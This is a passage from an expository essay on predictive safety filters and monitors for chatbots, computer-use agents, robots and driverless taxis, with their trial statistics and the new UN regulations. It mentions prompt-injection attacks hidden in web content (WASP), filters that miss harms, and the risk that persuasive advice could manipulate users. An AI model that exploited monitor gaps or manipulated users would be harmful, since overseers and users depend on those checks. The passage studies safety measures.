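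The human model is the set of reactions the designer considers possible at each point in the conversation. It can include every reaction, or leave out reckless ones such as knowingly doing something harmful. The rest of the formulation is the pursuit game described by the Isaacs equation, with the agent's replies and the person's reactions in place of the players' movements.

### Harmless replies that lead to harm

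Suppose someone takes tablets for epilepsy, and stopping them suddenly could cause a seizure. The person tells a chatbot that the tablets make them tired, and it confirms that tiredness is a common side effect. The person adds that they have had no seizures for two years, and it explains that some people eventually come off the medicine. Both replies are true and neither recommends stopping, but the person stops taking the tablets that night.

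To build a filter for this conversation, a designer might divide it into stages and assume the following reactions:

| User's stage | Possible stages after a plain factual reply | Possible stages after a clear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Content with the tablets | Content or doubtful | Content |
| Doubtful | Doubtful or decided to stop | Content or doubtful |
| Decided to stop | Decided or stopped | Decided or stopped |

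The safe stages are computed in the same way as for the machining arm's shield. "Stopped" is removed because it is harmful, and then "decided to stop" is removed because no reply at that stage can guarantee that the user won't stop. The other two stages are safe. The filter allows the reply about tiredness, but once the user is doubtful, it replaces the next factual reply with a warning not to stop suddenly and a suggestion to ask their doctor about the tiredness. A filter that looked only one turn ahead would allow the factual reply, since the worst immediate result is a decision to stop, but if the user did decide to stop, it would have no safe reply on the next turn.

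The result depends entirely on which user reactions the designer assumes are possible. A user can stop taking the tablets at any time, whatever the chatbot writes. If the designer includes that possibility at every stage, the safe set is empty, as it was for the corridor robot that could not back away as fast as a person could approach. Refusing to answer doesn't help, because the user may also stop after a refusal.

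### What the theorem guarantees

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if a conversation starts in a state that passes the filter's check, it stays out of the failure set for every reaction in the human model. But the failure set contains only what the system recognises as possible harm, so a conversation still counts as safe if the system misses the harm. They acknowledge that a chatbot may not notice how a racist remark has affected a user.

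The equation for the ideal filter also averages over what the system might observe next. Suppose a reply has a 90% chance of leading to a safety value of +1 and a 10% chance of leading to −1, which is unsafe. The average is +0.8, so the filter allows the reply. To support the theorem, the equation would need to use the value for the worst possible observation instead of the average.

The paper proposes the filter but does not test it. Its evidence that a model can detect harm is anecdotal. When Bajcsy and Fisac gave GPT-4 a conversation about making popcorn in a covered bowl, its response included warnings that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up. A working filter would have to detect these hazards before the chatbot gave the instructions.

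### Guardrails in homes and schools

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) makes a similar case and describes a working design, the Grounded Observer. A language model proposes a reply, and a separate observer scores it against a set of rules. In one example, the observer estimates the user's frustration at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which triggers a rule that replies must score at least 0.50 for empathy. A reply that scores 0.47 passes if the rule allows a tolerance of 0.05, but not if it allows only 0.01. If a reply fails, the model tries again or the system uses a prepared fallback.

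Ramnauth and colleagues describe three earlier deployments of the observer:

- A system for small talk, where the observer kept replies short and casual. They compared it with a model that had only been prompted to make small talk, which gradually drifted back to offering facts and help.
- A robot that helped adults with autism practise small talk at home. It skipped a session if it detected several people in conversation.
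- A robot that helped upset pupils calm down in a school over about a month.

They present these as "existence proofs" and accept that the deployments do not show the observer works better than other methods. The deployments are still informative about fallbacks. In the school, detailed and helpful answers could prolong a child's distress, so a shorter sentence or silence was often better. Sometimes the robot had to interrupt a child who was stuck on one topic.

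The observer's rules can take the history of the conversation into account, but checking how the conversation might continue has only been proposed. Suppose a user tells a support chatbot that nobody would care if they disappeared. A sympathetic reply suggesting rest might pass a check of its wording, so Ramnauth and colleagues, who give this example, suggest having a second language model simulate how the user might respond to it. If many of the simulated conversations led to a crisis, the observer would reject the reply and start a crisis procedure.

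### Steering back instead of refusing

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, built and tested a filter that looks ahead. They trained a small language model, ReGuard, using reinforcement learning on the eventual outcomes of actions in a simulator. It learned to predict whether an action would lead to failure and to suggest a safer one.

In the main test, the models received a written description of a road with obstacles and chose whether to steer left, right or straight on.

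| Method | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on an AI judge's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's advantage over the general-purpose models is large, though those models are now old and were not trained for this task. ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its steering, catching only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard would have failed to recover. The monitor had learned to overestimate ReGuard's ability to recover, which is a serious fault because the filter intervenes only when it predicts failure.

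Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect other language models and compared it with a version of Llama Guard, a filter that flags and blocks unsafe outputs. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action, whereas a real car would keep moving. The models reached their goal no more often with Llama Guard than without it. Adding a recovery method hardly helped, because Llama Guard had learned to detect failures only one step ahead, when it was often too late to recover.

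In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is too small to show much.

The last test is the closest to a conversation. ReGuard gave written advice to a driver, played by another language model, whenever it classified the driver's intended action as unsafe.

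| Simulated driver | Reached the goal alone | Reached the goal with advice | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular character | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Follows advice only if it seems urgent | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

ReGuard's prompt in this test included the right action, so the test measured how well it could get the driver to follow correct advice. When it advised at every step, ReGuard got the ordinary driver to the goal in 84.9% of runs, compared with 82.4% for its untrained version. With the driver who needed convincing, the figures were 53.3% and 42.9%, so training helped mostly with persuasion.

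In one run with that driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. A real driver who received such warnings at most steps might soon ignore them. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that somebody could also use the same methods to manipulate users.

### Agents that use computers

A software agent may take many steps between messages from its user. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that need the old version later break. The paper's filter uses a language model to predict both an action's immediate result and its longer-term effect on the task, and checks these predictions against written safety policies. If every proposed action is too risky, the filter gives the agent the reason and has it revise its plan.

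Chen and colleagues report a safety score above 97.6% on both their benchmarks and up to 21.4% better task performance than filters that check only the current action. The 21.4% gain comes from WASP, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in web content. Chen and colleagues classify all WASP attacks as short-term risks, so this gain is not evidence that the filter handles delayed harm better.

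*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) addresses harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to that folder. Each step looks routine, but together they publish a confidential document. DreamGuard uses a small neural network to track the risk, and it can hold or block an action but does not suggest a better one. On recorded runs that ended in this kind of harm, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of cases. When supervising running agents, it achieved a safety rate of 72.92%, which left more than a quarter of cases unsafe, and preserved 90.38% of task performance. Lin and colleagues report that this was the best balance among the filters they tested.

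DreamGuard sets its thresholds by conformal prediction, using only safe runs. This can limit how often it interrupts a harmless task, but it provides no bound on how often it misses a harmful one. Bounding the misses would require calibrating it on harmful runs that resemble future ones, which is hard because attackers keep inventing new kinds of attack.

Both filters mainly predict how software will respond, which is easier than predicting how a person will. For example, an operating system that blocks the deletion of a protected file today will normally block it tomorrow.

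### Measuring a conversation and bounding a reaction

The corridor robot's safety margin is a distance that anyone can check with a tape measure, whereas a frustration score of 0.82 is a classifier's output. Another classifier might give 0.6, and no instrument can show which is right. Ramnauth and colleagues accept that their observer can enforce a rule only as well as it detects the features the rule depends on, and that it may fail without anyone noticing.

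People also disagree about what counts as harm. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest inferring users' needs from rules set by society, the common sense that language models have learned, what users report about themselves, and how they behave. These sources can conflict. A patient who understands the risk of a seizure may still choose to stop treatment, and a filter that always classifies stopping as harm would make the agent keep arguing with them.

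The user's reactions are even harder to bound, because a single sentence can lead someone to do almost anything they are able to do, whereas walking speed has a physical limit. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using a language model to generate a wide range of possible reactions. But if 100 simulated users all keep taking their tablets, the true rate of stopping among simulated users could still be as high as about 3%. The rate among real users could be higher, because they may not resemble the simulated ones. Inala and colleagues ran into this problem even with a driving game, which is far simpler than a conversation.

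This choice made a large difference in the ReGuard test, which used simulated drivers. With advice at every step, changing one instruction about when the driver should listen reduced success from 84.9% to 53.3%. Pandya and colleagues did not test the advice on people, so it is unclear which simulated driver, if either, behaves like a real one.

### Can a world model include people?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee would have three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The world model should cover every possible future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen.

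Overestimating a car's braking distance works well. Overestimating what the person with epilepsy might do means assuming they could stop taking their tablets after any reply, which leaves no reply in the safe set. A narrower model of their behaviour depends on a prediction about people that nobody has proved. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out, in discussing robots, that there is no typical human. This seems to apply even more strongly to conversations, where so much depends on what the person believes and wants.

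Supporters can reply that the models are improving. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents can learn world models that engineers can analyse formally, and cites work that measures the error in such models. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that language models will supply the realistic human models that control engineers have lacked. They point to one that people could not distinguish from a human player in the negotiation game Diplomacy. However, a model can seem human in ordinary play and still miss the rare reactions that a guarantee has to cover.

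Other recent work is more cautious. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate prediction alone does not make a system safe, because errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory or the way it evaluates outcomes. Chen and colleagues avoid simulating several steps ahead because they consider such predictions unreliable when the environment may change or an attacker may intervene. Bajcsy and Fisac themselves expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

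The proposal is more convincing when the specification barely depends on people. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model with only as much detail as the specification and setting need. Suppose an agent must never let a user's bank balance fall below next month's rent. If the bank enforces that limit on the agent's payments, a proof about those payments needs the account rules but no model of the user's mind. The user could still follow bad advice from the agent and spend the rent money.

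A guarantee about advice would have to include such decisions, and engineers would need records of what users did after real conversations to calibrate it. A chatbot's operator rarely has these records. In the epilepsy example, the conversation ends before the user stops taking the tablets, so the transcript looks the same as one from a user who kept taking them.

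## Testing the guarantee with people and in service

A hospital can check its delivery robot's assumptions about people more easily than an operator can check a chatbot's, because the robot's sensors record how people move around it. The recordings show whether the robot hit anybody and whether people behaved as the human model assumes, for example by never walking faster than 1.5 metres per second. Test reports tend to concentrate on collisions, but people can act outside the human model every day for a long time before anyone gets hurt.

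### What each kind of test can reveal

Engineers can write each assumption as a monitor, a small program that continuously checks one condition. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that the monitors used to judge simulated tests are much like those used on a machine at runtime, so a team can use the same set from the first simulation onwards. The kinds of test differ mainly in how the people behave.

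| Test | How people behave | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | As the programmed human model dictates | Software faults and rare combinations of events | Any behaviour the model leaves out |
| Replay of recordings | As they did on the day, whatever the machine does now | Real speeds and turns that break a bound | Reactions to the machine |
| Laboratory or virtual reality | They react, but know they are in a study | Reactions, learning within a session, opinions | Behaviour in real danger or after months of use |
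| Supervised trial on site | They react in the real setting, with an operator nearby | Crowding and other local difficulties | Rare events, and anything the operator's presence prevents |
| Service records | As they normally do | Rare events and slow changes in habits | Causes, if the machine logged too little |

Replay can count collisions that would not happen and miss ones that would, because recorded people do not react to the robot. In one recording, a person walks down the middle of the corridor while the robot keeps to the wall. If engineers use this recording to test a new planner that prefers the middle, the recorded person walks straight into the robot, and the test counts a collision that a real person would have avoided by stepping aside. If the new planner overtakes people closely, a real person might be startled and step into the robot's path, but a recorded person walks on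 and the test misses the danger.

Replay is more reliable for checking predictions, as long as the robot drives as it did in the recording. Engineers can run a new predictor in the background while the old software controls the robot, and compare the predictions with what people do next.

### How many trials are enough

If each encounter has a chance p of failure and encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record still allows at 95% confidence:

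p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure makes the test longer. To support a rate below 1%, engineers need 299 trials with no failures or 473 with one.

The trials also have to be independent, and they rarely are when the same people take part repeatedly. Ten nurses who each pass the robot 30 times give 300 encounters, but if each nurse always behaves in the same way, the hospital has really observed only ten cases, and the plausible failure rate is up to 26%. Most people are neither perfectly consistent nor completely unpredictable. A common approximation divides the number of trials by

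1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's trials are, from 0 to 1. With 30 trials each and a ρ of 0.2, the 300 encounters are worth about 44 independent ones, which support a failure rate below about 7%.

Small trials easily miss unusual people. If one visitor in 200 runs down the corridor, a trial with 20 visitors has a 90% chance of including no runners.

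A common benchmark for road deaths is 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the American average. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet does better, an operator needs about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Its fleet has only recently come close to that distance, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

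### What trials with people have found

A trial should measure stress as well as collisions. Lasota, Fong and Shah (2017), in *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish physical safety from psychological safety, which means freedom from harmful stress and discomfort. They describe a hypothetical factory robot that works with a sharp blade and stops whenever somebody gets too close. It never cuts anyone, but working beside it could be stressful enough to affect people's health. A violation count would not detect this stress, so a trial also needs questionnaires or physiological measurements.

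Some of the methods from earlier sections have been tested with real people. The last column of this table gives the highest failure rate that would still be consistent with seeing no failures, counting each person or run as one independent trial.

| Study | People and task | Main result | Plausible failure rate after a perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inala and colleagues | 18 people drove the other vehicle from a keyboard | Faster than a careful planner, but somewhat less safe | 15% |
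| Oh and colleagues | 29 of 83 people drove with the smooth filter in a racing simulator | Fewer failures than unassisted drivers, and better ratings than the last-resort filter | 10% |
| Thumm and colleagues | 6 people recorded beside a stationary arm | 93% of the unfiltered distance when replayed | 39% |
| Trautman and colleagues | 108 runs through cafeteria crowds with the best planner | 19% of runs unsafe | 3% |
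| Bansal and colleagues | 1 person near a small wheeled robot | Demonstration only | 95% |

These trials set out to compare methods or show that one works on a real machine, and none was large enough to support a guarantee of 99%, even if nothing had gone wrong. The strongest numbers in this field therefore come from simulated people. Researchers tested at least nine of the methods described above only on simulated people or recordings: the filters of Hu and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, Cosner and colleagues, and Nakamura and Bansal; the calibrated planners of Lindemann and colleagues and of Gonzales and colleagues; the two schemes that recalibrate as people respond; and the advice-giving ReGuard.

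The filter in the keyboard study did worse with real people than with simulated ones. If a trial reports how often people break each assumption, as well as how often collisions occur, readers don't have to guess the reason for such a difference. The count of broken assumptions is useful even when there are no collisions.

Comparing two filters takes more people than testing one. If the true violation rate is 10% with one filter and 5% with the other, a trial needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Engineers can reduce the number by having everybody try both filters in random order, though people may then carry habits from one filter to the other.

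Ratings also need careful interpretation, because people who feel safe around a machine may stop watching it, as some did with the car that displayed when it would yield. A high comfort score with more breaches of the assumed distance may be an early sign of complacency.

### What driverless taxis' records show

Driverless taxis provide large records of how a machine moves among people who did not volunteer for a test. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's taxis with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. Their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

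The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, whereas people leave many crashes unreported, including some that cause injuries. The researchers therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept 159 of 736 incidents across all companies, counting doubtful cases as reportable. Driverless Waymo taxis were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

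| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

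The overall reduction is convincing, and Teoh and colleagues find it consistent with earlier studies that used other methods. The data are least informative about pedestrians and cyclists, who are the hardest people to model. With one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, the results could reflect either a large improvement or a clear deterioration. By June 2026 the fleet had driven more than five times as far, so a new analysis should give much narrower intervals.

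A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. Most of what outsiders know about driverless fleets concerns Waymo, because it publishes detailed mileage and its competitors publish little or none. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that met the same test, but outsiders cannot calculate a comparable rate without the cars' mileage.

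Some of the comparisons are biased in the taxis' favour. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% below that of human drivers, but 31 of the 64 taxis had nobody inside who could be hurt. The absence of deaths is also weaker evidence than it seems. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

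These rates also combine many versions of the software. Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, Waymo averaged about 12 million driverless miles a month. One month of data on a single version could therefore show, at best, that it causes fewer than about 24 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than 20 times the benchmark.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that federal monitoring needs improvement. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than humans is not enough to make a fleet safe, because the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They want regulators to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, keep one record per crash, and state whether the automation, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just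 before impact.

### Why few crashes do not confirm the model

A collision usually happens only when somebody breaks an assumption and several other things also go wrong. Suppose one person in 200 walks faster than the corridor robot's assumed limit, and all but one in 1,000 of these fast walkers have room to pass or step aside in time. With 500 encounters a day, the hospital can expect about one contact every 400 days. It would consider this an excellent record, although people would be breaking the assumption two or three times a day.

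A guarantee like RSS assumes that drivers keep a safe distance behind the car. The drivers who hit the 13 taxis from behind probably did not. Crash data leave out drivers who followed too closely without hitting anything, so they undercount how often drivers break this rule.

Crash statistics can leave out the evidence most useful for testing a human model. Companies reported 39 incidents of contact with pedestrians, and the researchers judged only six serious enough for a police report. Leaving out the other 33 makes the comparison with human drivers fair, but engineers would want to examine all 39, because in each one a person and the car came close enough to touch. Since June 2025 the federal reporting order has also set a minimum level of property damage, so fewer minor collisions between vehicles will appear in the public record.

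### What a single collision means

One collision can refute a worst-case guarantee, but only after somebody has established what went wrong. Take a corridor robot that assumes a walking speed of up to 1.5 metres per second, should brake at 1 metre per second squared, and is supposed to be stationary whenever a collision happens. After a contact, the log might show any of the following:

| What the log shows | Explanation | What to correct |
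|---|---|---|
| The person was moving at 2.5 metres per second | A false assumption about people | The speed limit in the human model |
| The person was half a metre nearer than the sensors reported | A sensing fault | The sensors or the error allowed for them |
| The robot braked at only 0.6 metres per second squared | A false assumption about the machine | The brakes or the assumed braking rate |
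| Every assumption held, but the robot was still moving | A mistake in the proof or in the code that implements it | The proof or the code |
| The robot was already standing still | No violation of the guarantee | Perhaps where and how the robot stops |

Several of these can be true at once, so the log must contain the raw sensor data, the position the robot calculated, the limits it was using, the action the planner proposed, the filter's decision and the robot's actual movement. Without the raw data, an investigator cannot tell whether a person ran or the robot detected them late.

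Finding the cause is harder when a single neural network does the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a paper on such "end-to-end" systems that Japan submitted to UN regulators in October 2026. The paper raises concerns that the systems' decision-making is opaque, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the root causes of accidents are hard to find. A separate safety filter would help because it has its own explicit limits and records each decision.

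A probabilistic guarantee can still hold after a collision. If it permits failure in 0.1% of encounters, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent encounters can be as high as 63%. Engineers should still investigate, because the collision may have a cause that will recur.

Real incidents do not always fit the cases the designer considered. In 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged them and probably made their injuries worse. A limit on walking speed does not cover a person thrown by a collision, and a guarantee that the car will avoid collisions does not cover what it should do after one. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and a fatal one involving an Uber test vehicle in 2018 were each enough to shut down a company's programme.

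More recently, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in 2026. To judge what such a collision shows about a model of human behaviour, investigators have to establish how the child moved, when the car detected them and how hard it braked. If the child ran out in a way the model excluded, its designers also have to explain why they excluded it from a model for use near schools.

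### Monitoring the assumptions in service

The robot should log every breach of an assumed limit, whether or not it led to an incident. Each entry should include the time and place, the size of the breach, the distance between the robot and the person, and what the robot did. Engineers can then see, for example, whether people run mostly at shift changes or outside the emergency department.

How to respond depends on the kind of assumption. A worst-case limit allows no exceptions, so one reliable measurement above 1.5 metres per second shows that it is false for this hospital. The engineers can raise the limit, slow the robot at the times and places where people run, or restate the guarantee so that it excludes runners, though this last change does not make the robot any safer.

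A conformal region allows for some misses, so its monitor needs a threshold. If the region should contain 95% of people, the hospital can expect about ten misses in every batch of 200 encounters, and it could recalibrate after 18 or more. This threshold gives a false alarm in about 1% of batches when the true miss rate is still 5%, and detects the change in about 70% of batches when the rate has doubled to 10%. The engineers should also run this check separately for wheelchair users, children and sudden turns.

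Near misses are more common than collisions and can give an earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission paper, also from October 2026, that distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses and risky behaviour. The Commission's research tested simple measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recorded driving. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the crash could be identified 88% of the time from the distance to the vehicle ahead and 83% of the time from the time until the two vehicles would collide.

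Those scores are good enough for following trends but not for judging individual events. With the better score, a threshold might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of ordinary stretches of driving. A fleet with one crash for every 100,000 ordinary stretches would then get about 20,000 false flags per crash. A month-to-month rise in flags would still be informative.

The number of filter interventions is also worth tracking, but a change in it can have several causes. It may rise because people have started walking closer to the robot or because a new planner drives more aggressively. It may fall because the planner has improved or because a dirty sensor no longer detects people. Comparing the number of interventions with the number of people the robot detects, and with an independent count from a corridor camera, would help to distinguish these causes.

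Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention that people tire between morning and evening and that their abilities change over months. They also expect that people may become less expressive around a robot as the novelty wears off, which would remove cues the robot uses to predict what they will do. The hospital should therefore compare breaches by time of day and by month, and track regular staff separately from visitors.

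A software update can undo earlier evidence even if it seems unrelated to safety. What the engineers have to recheck depends on what changed:

- A new planner leaves a worst-case proof about the filter intact, but people may respond to it differently, so the engineers must measure prediction errors again.
- New perception software changes the sensing errors that the proof allows for.
- A change to the filter requires a new proof, or at least a check that the old one still applies.

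They can test the new version on replays of every logged breach and near miss, then run it on a few robots before installing it on the rest.

The hospital should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the robot. Reasonable grounds might include any contact while the robot is moving, any collision in which all the assumptions held, and a breach rate that stays above its limit after recalibration. Deciding beforehand makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, written for the UK's Department for Transport, covers in-service monitoring of similar machines, driverless pods and shuttles that travel at up to 20 miles per hour.

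### What vehicle rules require

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life, and must show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible. They must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor and report its performance after deployment, and fit each vehicle with a recorder for safety-relevant data. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month later.

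UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 are parallel texts. The first is for countries that use the UN's system of vehicle approvals, and the second is for countries in a separate agreement, including the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country in that agreement is expected to start adopting all or part of the global regulation, but may decline if it gives written reasons.

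The rules contain few fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a session report in which Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single performance metric. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, says regulators expect manufacturers to combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data because no single method is sufficient.

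A formal guarantee could be one argument in a safety case. For example, a proof of the following distance could support the claim that the car never runs into the vehicle ahead. The evidence would have to include measurements of how hard drivers brake, tests of the car's brakes and response time, and a plan for detecting drivers who brake harder than the proof assumes. NHTSA's list of what the draft contains does not mention mathematical proofs, so a manufacturer could presumably make its case without one.

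The crash studies compare a car with the average driver, so they do not show whether it drives as well as a competent human. To show that, a manufacturer needs to compare the car with attentive, sober drivers.

The reporting rules require manufacturers to tell regulators about "critical and significant occurrences", and GlobalAutoRegs lists draft guidance with report templates and thresholds for the critical ones. A harmless breach of an assumption may well fall below such a threshold, so a manufacturer that wants to know whether its human model is still true should log these breaches even if no regulator asks for them.

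Regulators are still working on the details. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK points out that Regulation No. 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements. The European Commission has proposed amendments on safety management and monitoring. In the United States, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July 2026. The update may include chapters on safety cases and continuous monitoring, and NHTSA plans to accept comments until July 2027.

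Regulation No. 185 applies to road vehicles, from light four-wheelers to buses and lorries. It does not cover the delivery robot in the corridor or the arm in the machining cell, though the arm has its own standards. A hospital that wants audited safety management, a data recorder and reports of near misses for its robots would have to require them in its contract with the supplier.
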